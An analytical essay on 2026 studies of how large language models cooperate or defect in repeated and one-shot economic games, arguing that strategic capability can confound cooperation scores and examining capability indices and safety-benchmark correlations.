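*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The answers describe a strategy, so the researchers could calculate whether it was an equilibrium.

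The continuation probability (δ) was 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Claude and Llama did not change their strategies across these values. As the game became more likely to end, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after it had exploited its partner and after mutual defection. These adjustments were sensible, but neither Gemini's nor GPT-5's strategies were equilibria at any of the four values. Llama's strategy was an equilibrium at all of them because it always used grim trigger, which is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5. Whether an agent plays an equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't show whether it responds to incentives.

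Claude's strategy shows how an agent can be cooperative and still exploitable. It defected for one round after a partner exploited it, then cooperated again after mutual defection. A partner who always defects therefore alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, defecting earns more whenever the game might end. Claude kept this strategy even at δ = 0.5.

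Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs, with R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + *x* and P = *x*. The equilibrium threshold is then *x*/10, so raising *x* makes cooperation harder to justify. GPT-5 came close to always defecting when *x* was very large. Claude kept its usual strategy until *x* reached 10, where mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection.

In a separate test, the models played ten-round games against one another and against copies of themselves. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, four still cooperated in every round, while GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of each game and then defected.

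Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models used backward induction. That is accurate, but it need not be a weakness in GPT-5, which waited until round ten to defect. Every partner except its own copy cooperated to the end. Against a partner that would have defected in response to an earlier defection, waiting until round ten earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while defecting from round nine earns 30. GPT-5 would have gained by defecting sooner only against its copy, which also defected in round ten. The other four models gave up 2 points by cooperating in the last round, when defecting earns more whatever the partner does. They may have been kind, or they may have overlooked that the partner could no longer retaliate.

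Kindness seems a less likely explanation for some models' cooperation, given how they responded to a change in instructions. When the prompt for the game of "several rounds" also told Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to maximize their own points, they switched to defecting almost always. In a long game, conditional cooperation with a willing partner would have earned them more. These models seem either to have associated self-interest with defection without working out which strategy would earn the most points, or to have expected partners with the same instruction to defect.

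### Adding the calculation to one model

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) varied how a single model, Qwen 3.5-27B, reached decisions. Two copies played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5, which has an equilibrium threshold of 0.4 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.7. The game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75, so it easily met both thresholds. Kang also prompted each copy to expect its partner to follow a cooperative strategy that punishes defection for three rounds and then forgives.

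In one version, the model answered directly, with its reasoning switched off. In another, it first predicted the partner's next move and then chose its best reply for that round. In a third, it only named the strategy its partner seemed to be using, and a program then simulated how each of the model's possible strategies would do against that partner and played the most profitable one.

Over 20 games, pairs that used direct answers or predictions never cooperated with each other between rounds 190 and 200, while pairs that used the simulation did so 99.5% of the time. When the players had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, the rates were 0% for direct answers, 15% for predictions and 72.7% for the simulation.

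All three versions used the same model, and in the third, a program built only to maximize its own player's payoff chose the actions. A nearly perfect cooperation score can therefore come from calculation alone. The predict-and-reply method asked the model to compare outcomes in the current round only, and in a prisoner's dilemma that comparison always favors defection. The method's score of zero is weak evidence of what the model would prefer if it considered the whole game.

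Kang proposes games of fixed length as a control, but these results come from the games with a random ending. They don't establish whether the program would stop cooperating if the last round were announced. A close comparison would use games with an announced length of about 203 rounds, the average length of the random games.

Kang's other measure scores whether agents reach any equilibrium, so it counts mutual defection and mutual cooperation as equally successful. All three methods scored 100% on it in the prisoner's dilemma, in a separate experiment without the added expectation of a cooperative partner, but that score doesn't show whether the agents cooperated.

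### Smaller models and the effect of training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how training changes these responses. The study tested seven small open models after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds together, and the prompt gave the chance of another round as 99%.

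One of the games was a three-player donation game in which each player could pay *c* to give *b* to each of the other two. A selfish player facing grim trigger should cooperate if δ is at least *c*/2*b*. Across Liu and colleagues' payoffs, this threshold ranged from 0.42 to 0.91, so cooperation was always an equilibrium. With up to 40 past rounds visible, the pretrained versions cooperated 54.3% of the time at both the lowest and highest thresholds, close to the 50% expected from random choice. The fully trained versions cooperated between 8.7% and 11.7% of the time.

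In the public goods game, the fully trained versions responded more to the payoffs. When the return on each contributed token fell from 0.8 to 0.4, their contribution rate fell from 42.2% to 31.4%, while the pretrained versions' rate fell from 59.8% to 57.2%. The versions that were more sensitive to payoffs also cooperated less, even in games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and earns everyone more. Training may also have changed the models' dispositions or what they expected of a partner, so the whole difference can't be attributed to competence.

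Liu and colleagues also showed the models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. This changed the models' choices, but the effect varied between games and versions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that smaller models, and pretrained models of every size, gave one fixed response whether or not the game had a known end. A larger model changed its overall strategy when the end was known but didn't defect in the last round, as if it had recognized a type of game without working through the rounds. According to the same paper, the models that defected in the last round of Affonso's games were larger than any it tested, so backward induction may appear only in more capable models.

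### When players don't know how long the game is

All of these interpretations depend on what the players knew. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of seven models, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first version had compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of defection in every round. When the researchers checked the transcripts, they found that every game had lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts had included only the number of the current round and no information about when the game would end.

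The models cooperated in 94.5% of valid responses in the first two rounds and in 89.5% in the last five. If they had known that round 15 was the last, cooperating in it would have suggested a disposition to cooperate or a mistake. They didn't know, so a selfish player who thought the game would probably continue could have made the same choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison and now report the cooperation rate without a benchmark.

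Hidden endings are common in this research. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ended its games after at most ten periods but didn't tell the agents about this limit. The games in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) lasted thirty rounds, and the prompt said only that there was a good chance of another round. Hiding the ending helps prevent last-round defection, but a "good chance" could mean a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. A researcher who doesn't know what probability the model assumed can't tell whether cooperation was in the model's interest.

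The audit also found an error that tied cooperation scores to the way models reason. The original study had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used up this limit before giving an answer in 1,498 of its 1,920 decisions, and the software recorded each empty answer as defection. This made cooperation across all seven models appear to fall to 76%.

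## How does the mix of games decide which way capability biases the scores?

To measure general cooperativeness, researchers usually run several games, called a battery, and either average the scores or look for a general factor. More capable agents will tend to look more cooperative if cooperating is the better strategy in most of the games, and less cooperative if defecting is. Two batteries can therefore rank the same agents in opposite orders, even if none of the agents cares about others.

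### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It treats an agent's score in game *j* as a sum of four parts:

score in game *j* = average for game *j* + (λⱼ × disposition) + (γⱼ × capability) + noise

Each game j has its own loadings, λⱼ and γⱼ, which measure how strongly the score depends on the agent's disposition to cooperate and on its capability, respectively.

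The disposition loading, λⱼ, should be positive or zero, because caring more about others gives an agent no reason to cooperate less. It is close to zero in games where selfish agents cooperate anyway, as the imagined selfish agent did when the game was likely to continue.

The capability loading, γⱼ, can have either sign. Suppose less capable agents have a higher lapse rate, meaning that they make a larger share of their choices at random. In a game with two actions, a random choice is cooperative half the time, so

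cooperation rate = (1 − lapse rate) × competent rate + lapse rate × 50%,

where the competent rate is how often agents would cooperate if they made no random choices. If that rate is 10%, as it might be in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, agents with a lapse rate of 40% cooperate 26% of the time, and agents that never lapse cooperate 10% of the time. Here capability lowers the score. If the competent rate is 90%, as it might be in a repeated game, the same improvement raises cooperation from 74% to 90%.

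Capability therefore moves scores away from 50% and towards whatever most competent agents do. The usual rule is that γⱼ is negative in games that reward defection and positive in games that reward cooperation, but this assumes that most competent agents are selfish. If 70% of them cared enough about the other player to cooperate in one-shot games, γⱼ would be positive in those games too.

The harmony game is a clear case where capability raises cooperation scores, because each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that models without reasoning often failed to cooperate in it, while reasoning models cooperated in every round. Even a selfish agent should cooperate in this game, so a lack of kindness can't explain the failures.

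The model also predicts how scores in two games, *j* and *k*, vary together. If disposition and capability are unrelated and the noise in each game is independent, then

covariance of *j* and *k* = λⱼλₖ × variance of disposition + γⱼγₖ × variance of capability.

Covariance is correlation before rescaling, so if every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is λⱼλₖ + γⱼγₖ. The capability term, γⱼγₖ, is positive whenever the two γ loadings have the same sign, even if both are negative.

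### Correlations between games

Suppose there are two one-shot games and two repeated ones, and disposition has no effect on any of them, so every λ is zero. If γ is −0.6 in the one-shot games and +0.6 in the repeated games, two games of the same kind correlate at +0.36, and a one-shot game correlates with a repeated game at −0.36.

A researcher who ran only one kind of game could mistake this correlation for a sign of cooperativeness, as with the imagined selfish and random agents. The average score on the two one-shot games would correlate with capability at −0.73, and the average score on the two repeated games at +0.73.

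When the analysis includes all four games, the main factor separates agents that cooperate in one-shot games and defect in repeated ones from agents that do the reverse. A disposition to cooperate could not produce this pattern by itself, because it would push scores in the same direction in every game.

Real agents may differ in both disposition and capability. The table shows what happens when disposition has the same loading in all four games.

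| Disposition loading | Capability loading (one-shot, repeated) | Correlation within a kind | Correlation across kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0, 0 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| 0 | −0.6, +0.6 | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| 0.4 | −0.6, +0.6 | +0.52 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | −0.6, +0.6 | +0.72 | 0 |

Within one kind of game, the correlations are the same whether disposition alone or capability alone drives the scores. Only a comparison across kinds can distinguish the two, and it can also mislead. When both loadings have a size of 0.6, the effects of disposition and capability on the correlation across kinds cancel. A researcher would then conclude that cooperation in one-shot games is unrelated to cooperation in repeated games, although the same disposition influences both. If the effect of disposition is somewhat weaker, the correlation across kinds is negative.

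These figures assume that disposition and capability are unrelated, but developers might, for example, put more effort into the character of their most capable models. Any correlation between the two adds a third term to the covariance, (λⱼγₖ + λₖγⱼ) times the covariance of disposition and capability. If more capable agents are also kinder, this term makes one-shot games less correlated with one another and repeated games more correlated.

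### Average scores

Averaging can hide the effect of capability without removing it from the individual games. Suppose γ is −0.30 in one-shot games and +0.15 in repeated games, and a third of the battery is one-shot. An agent whose capability is one standard deviation above the mean scores 0.30 lower than the average agent in each one-shot game and 0.15 higher in each repeated game. The effects on its overall average cancel:

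(1/3 × −0.30) + (2/3 × 0.15) = 0.

Capability is still a confound even though the average score now has no correlation with it. It adds 0.09 to the correlation between any two one-shot games and about 0.02 to the correlation between two repeated games, and it subtracts about 0.05 from the correlation between a one-shot game and a repeated one. A factor analysis uses these correlations, so capability would still distort it.

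The average score can be useful when capability's effects do cancel across games. If disposition also raises scores in every game, agents' averages will differ only because of disposition and noise. But the right balance of games depends on loadings that the researcher doesn't know in advance. With equal numbers of the two kinds of game, the net loading would be −0.075, and with 80% repeated games it would be +0.06. A new set of models could also upset the balance, because the loadings depend on how competent agents in that set behave.

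Two agents with the same average can also behave very differently, as the selfish and random agents did. Someone choosing an agent for a single transaction with a stranger would need its one-shot scores as well as its average.

### The design of CoopEval

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, is a useful test of these ideas because it kept the models and the basic games the same while changing whether cooperating was to a player's advantage. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

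The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at the same time, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2 points, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other. If both name 5, they both earn 5, but two selfish players who reason step by step end up naming 2.

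After the one-shot games, the models played under four kinds of arrangement:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a continuation probability of 0.8, which is high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners each round and could see their new partner's record. A fuller version also included the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players could let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's choice depended on how many players had delegated to it.
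- **Contracts.** Players could agree to pay one another for taking particular actions.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating to it never earns less than choosing for oneself, and earns more if the partner also delegates. A good contract might require each player to pay 2 points to a partner who cooperates. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. With the contract, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

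Every model in CoopEval was told to maximize its own points. If the models follow that instruction, it should push the disposition loadings in the loading model towards zero. CoopEval's results are therefore weak evidence about which models would be kind without the instruction, but they are useful for detecting capability effects.

### Cooperation rates in CoopEval

The main results are reported in points rather than cooperation rates. The appendix gives average points for each game, which is enough to calculate how often players cooperated in three of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players earn 4 points between them if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. The cooperation rate is therefore the average points per player minus 1. Contracts don't affect this calculation because they only move points from one player to another.

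| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | First player in trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 89% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 67% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 43% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 81% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 78% |

Cooperation rose under every arrangement, but by very different amounts. Repetition worked well with one partner and much less well with two, even though cooperation was an equilibrium in both cases. A battery with several repeated public goods games would therefore give different results from one with several repeated prisoner's dilemmas, although both types are called "repeated games".

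Without any incentive, almost all the cooperation came from GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues report that it cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points about 80% of the time. The newer models nearly always defected. The average points imply similar rates, with GPT-4o cooperating in about 47% of its one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and about 21% of its one-shot public goods games. A ranking of the six models by one-shot cooperation would put GPT-4o, the oldest, first by a wide margin.

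### GPT-4o when cooperation pays

The next table compares GPT-4o's earnings with the other five models' average, again on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| Repetition | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.26 | 0.22 |
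| Mediation | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Contracts | 0.45 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o cooperated more than any other model when cooperating lowered its own payoff, but it earned the least under repetition, mediation and contracts, three of the arrangements that made cooperation profitable. The loading model predicts this pattern if GPT-4o's one-shot cooperation came from weak strategic competence.

Low earnings don't prove low cooperation, because an agent can earn little either by defecting and being punished or by cooperating and being exploited. GPT-4o may have had both problems under mediation. Tewolde and colleagues found that it often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which is a failure to cooperate when cooperation is in its interest. But in the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.08 points, more than the 2 points that mutual cooperation gives. That is possible only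 if some partners cooperated while Claude, or a mediator acting for it, defected. GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points in the same games, so it was probably one of the partners that cooperated.

Most of GPT-4o's shortfall under repetition came from the traveler's dilemma, where it earned 2.37 points and the average was 3.08. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it earned 1.75 points a round, close to the overall average of 1.77 and slightly more than Qwen. Finding a stable agreement is harder with the four possible prices in the traveler's dilemma than with the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, so this result fits a lack of competence better than a lack of goodwill.

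### Kindness or randomness in GPT-4o's choices

GPT-4o may still have had some regard for its partners despite being told to maximize its own points, but there is no sign of this in its written reasoning. In the one-shot games, Tewolde and colleagues found arguments about trust or social welfare only in a few responses from the reasoning version of Gemini.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found signs of randomness in a later version of GPT-4o. They told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate, since mutual cooperation leaves it better off than mutual defection. Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every level, and its cooperation rate rose only slowly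 with similarity. When they were told nothing about similarity, the other eight models defected essentially every time.

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. In the public goods game, a player who contributes loses half a point and gives the other two players half a point each, so others again gain twice what the player loses. An agent that gave each partner's points a fixed weight would therefore make the same choice in both games, cooperating if the weight was above one half. But GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell from about 47% in the prisoner's dilemma to 21% in the public goods game. A stable concern for others can't easily explain this drop, but the drop also means that GPT-4o did not choose at random with even odds in every game. It may have found the dominant action more easily when the payoffs came as a formula, or it may have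 acted as if it were less responsible for a group than for a single partner.

### Six models and one outlier

GPT-4o strongly influences any correlation in these data. Across all six models, average earnings without any arrangement correlate with earnings under mediation at 0.90, but the correlation falls to 0.22 without GPT-4o. The five newer models behaved so similarly in one-shot games that their small differences there predict almost nothing. In the covariance formula, removing GPT-4o sharply reduces the variance of capability, which shrinks the correlation that capability produces.

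Qwen's results are hard to fit to a single capability score. Like the stronger models, it defected in one-shot games, but Tewolde and colleagues found that it had trouble delegating consistently. Recognizing a dominant action in a small game apparently takes less competence than using a mediator well. One-shot games may therefore separate only the weakest models from the rest, while mediation also separates models in the middle.

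### Reputation as an exception

GPT-4o's earnings under reputation don't fit the pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned more than any other model in both versions, 1.58 and 1.59 points, against averages of 1.41 and 1.36. The version of Gemini without reasoning, which did very well with mediators and contracts, earned the least.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of arrangement can support cooperation among selfish players. Reputation needs a high enough continuation probability to do this and, for the strictest kind of equilibrium, the fuller record. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, and an individual gains from cooperating only if enough partners reward it. Many partners apparently didn't, since cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was around 40% or less. A researcher can't predict the sign of γ from the rules alone when the best choice depends this heavily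 on what other players do.

Tewolde suggests that the models may have found reputation hard to use because they had to interpret long histories and infer what each partner would do next. A contract instead states the new payoffs directly. The models cooperated less with the fuller record than with the shorter one, which fits this explanation. They also expressed uncertainty about other players far more often under reputation than under any other arrangement.

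### Selection for high earnings

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. Without incentives to cooperate, GPT-4o disappeared and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to at least 0.99.

Selection here always favored earnings, but it reduced cooperation in one setting and made it nearly universal in the others. Capability likewise raises cooperation scores in some games and lowers them in others. If developers train agents to earn more in games, a later test could show that the agents have become more or less cooperative, depending on which games the test includes. Either result could occur without any change in how much the agents care about others.

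### Larger batteries

The largest comparison of model size across cooperation games shows how a single estimate can combine opposing effects. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models in six games. They scored each model on a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is the selfish equilibrium. A tenfold increase in size moved a model between 0.05 and 0.06 closer to 0.

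The games differed far more than this. Models came close to the best outcome in 64% of cases in the weakest-link game but in only 0.5% in a game about a shared resource. In the weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. If everyone else chooses 10, a selfish player should also choose 10, because choosing 9 would reduce its earnings from 10 to 9. In the resource game, a player who takes one more token gains 1 point and loses 0.3 points from the shared pool, so a selfish player takes as much as it can.

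Competence should therefore raise cooperation in the weakest-link game, provided players expect high effort from one another, and lower it in the resource game. Kumar and colleagues' statistical model gave each game its own average but estimated a single effect of size for all six, so that estimate is a kind of average γ for these games. With more resource games and fewer weakest-link games, the estimated effect might have been smaller or changed sign.

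The mix of opponents can bias the scores in the same way as the mix of games. Affonso had models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. A selfish agent that worked out its opponent's strategy would cooperate for nine rounds with tit-for-tat and defect in every round against the other two. Adding more tit-for-tat opponents would therefore raise the cooperation scores of capable, selfish agents, while an agent that chose at random would still score 50%.

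The choice of opponents affects comparisons between large and small models in the same study. The 16 mostly smaller models played one another as well as the fixed strategies, but the nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies. The frontier Claude models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than the smaller Haiku models, which Affonso suggests may reflect their greater capability. Some of that gap could instead come from the different opponents.

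Comparisons among the 16 smaller models avoid this problem, and they contradict any simple rule about capability. Cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. γ can't be both positive and negative in the same battery, so if the newer models were generally more capable, something besides capability must also have changed. Affonso attributes the difference to how each company trains its models.

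The effect of capability may also be nonlinear. An agent that doesn't understand the payoffs cooperates about half the time. One that sees only that defection earns more in the current round hardly ever cooperates. One that also thinks about future rounds cooperates until near the end. Cooperation would then fall and later rise as capability increased, so the linear correlation between capability and cooperation across all the agents could be close to zero even if capability determined every choice.

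## How is general capability measured, and does cooperation follow it?

To test whether capability drives cooperation scores, researchers need a measure of capability that doesn't come from the cooperation games. They can use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks in areas such as mathematics, science and programming. No single benchmark covers every area, so researchers combine scores from many of them into an index.

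### How to build a capability index

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built an index from 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They first standardized the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a hard benchmark counted as much as an easy one. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, which is the first principal component. A model's capability score is its value on that sum:

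capability = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where each *z* is the model's standardized score on one benchmark and each *v* is that benchmark's weight.

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores. If the twelve benchmarks had been unrelated, each component would have accounted for about 8%. When *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. The average correlation among these benchmarks was 0.675, for which the formula gives 70%, so the share is largely another measure of how strongly the benchmarks correlate.

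This method needs every model's score on every benchmark, and few models have a complete set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets around the problem in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Other models with scores on both sets of benchmarks make it possible to compare two models that share no benchmark. The current index uses 41 benchmarks and covers only models with scores on at least four of them. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet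 set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Is there one general factor?

Recent studies have found that one dimension dominates benchmark scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single general factor among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

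The share of variation that the general factor explains depends on which models a study includes. Newer models outscore older ones on almost every benchmark, so scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly in a sample that spans several years. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but for 77% after he removed the trend over time. Among the four newest models, on four benchmarks, it accounted for 64%. This last figure is hard to interpret, since four models can differ along at most three dimensions, and the first would account for at least a third of the variation even in random data.

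In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Among older, open models, the factor may reflect size instead. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that standard factor models of benchmark scores measure little more than the number of parameters, the values an AI model learns in training.

A single index also leaves some abilities out. Zhu predicted each benchmark from the other eleven and found that three factors did slightly better than one, although one did better with some prediction methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that accounts for about half of the variation, and a weaker second one that is higher for models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models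 on this second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

This matters for cooperation research because developers also differ in how cooperative their models are. A difference between developers that remains after controlling for the general index could reflect disposition, or it could reflect abilities that the index doesn't measure. Epoch AI also points out that the general factor could arise without a single underlying ability, because developers work on many skills at once. In that case, a model with a high index could still be poor at reading payoffs if its developer had neglected that skill.

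### Safety scores and capability

Ren and colleagues built their index to test whether safety benchmarks actually measure capability. If they do, a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing". For each safety benchmark, they ranked the chat models by capability and by safety score, with higher scores meaning safer behavior, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

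| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

More capable models knew more about ethics but did worse on the two tests of behavior. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to measure capability than tests of propensities are, but they warn against relying on this distinction without checking the correlation with capability.

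*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* classifies correlations with capability below 0.4, including negative ones, as low, because such benchmarks are hard to use for safetywashing (presenting capability gains as safety progress). But a negative correlation matters as much for confounding as a positive one. The MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy scores correlate with capability at −0.50 and −0.67, so capability alone would make them correlate with each other at about +0.33, the product of the two. A researcher could mistake this for a general disposition to behave well.

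Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Kearns and Zhu later examined what the capability index measures. Cooperation studies have used simpler measures of capability. Kumar and colleagues used parameter counts for their 41 open models, and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared eight models' Chatbot Arena ratings with their success at helping one another when helping had no downside for the helper. The correlation was 0.16, but with only eight models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

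Parameter counts and Chatbot Arena ratings both have problems as substitute measures of general capability. Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, and the count doesn't change when a model reasons for longer. Chatbot Arena ratings come from people voting for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. A considerate tone may win votes, so adjusting a cooperation score for the rating could also remove part of the cooperative disposition. Kearns also cites evidence that developers distorted the rankings by selectively reporting their results.

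A single exam is easier to obtain but less informative. Ho and colleagues tested how well different measures predict the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Their index accounted for 85% of the variation in task length on a logarithmic scale. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median benchmark for 62%. Exams also stop distinguishing between models once most of them score close to 100%.

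A model's capability index value should come from the same reasoning setting the model used in the games. Otherwise, a researcher might pair its best benchmark results with choices it made without reasoning.

### Cooperation in 25 models

Affonso makes the strongest claim that cooperation is independent of capability. He analyzed 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers and concludes that the models' strategic personalities "cannot be inferred from capability benchmarks". His main evidence is that the models were similar in games of skill but very different in games of cooperation.

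The models' scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 in six coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching their choices, and from 0.54 to 0.90 in five games of strategic depth, such as guessing two thirds of the average guess. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, it was about 0.5, based on the published rates.

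These comparisons exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because they depend on whether the score counts cooperation or defection. If Affonso had counted defection, the coefficient would have been about 0.3, and his "48-fold" difference between the least and most cooperative models (1.5% and 71.5%) would have been 3.5-fold (98.5% and 28.5%). Cooperation still varied far more than the other two scores.

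Models that cooperated more did not consistently behave more generously or trustingly in other games. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest cooperation rate and the lowest trust score, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had one of the highest trust scores and cooperated only 19.9% of the time. The models that cooperated most also did not demand less when they bargained over money. These results count against a single disposition behind behavior in all of the games, whether or not capability affects some of them.

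Among the smaller models, cooperation rose from one generation to the next at Google and fell at OpenAI. Within each OpenAI generation, though, the larger Mini model cooperated more than the Nano model (38.5% against 15.1% for GPT-4.1, and 6.3% against 1.5% for GPT-5).

Both trends reversed among the frontier models. Cooperation fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rose from 23.0% in GPT-5.3 to 48.4% in GPT-5.4. These changes are too large to be noise and, like the earlier trends, are hard to explain by capability alone.

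### Three patterns in the last round

Affonso describes three patterns in the ten-round games, whose length the models knew. Some models still cooperated more than half the time in round ten, some cooperated until round nine and then stopped, and some defected throughout. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
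| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

GPT-4.1 shows the same strategic cooperation as Gemini 3 Pro, so this behavior doesn't require a very advanced model. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer and generally more capable than GPT-4.1, so it could probably have worked out that defecting earns more in the last round. Inability is therefore a less likely reason for its continued cooperation, though it may still have failed to apply the reasoning.

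Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have treated the last round like any other, cooperating if its opponent had just cooperated. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If about 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, these rates alone would produce its cooperation rate of about 57% in round ten. The 57% rate therefore doesn't mean that the model was undecided between cooperating and defecting.

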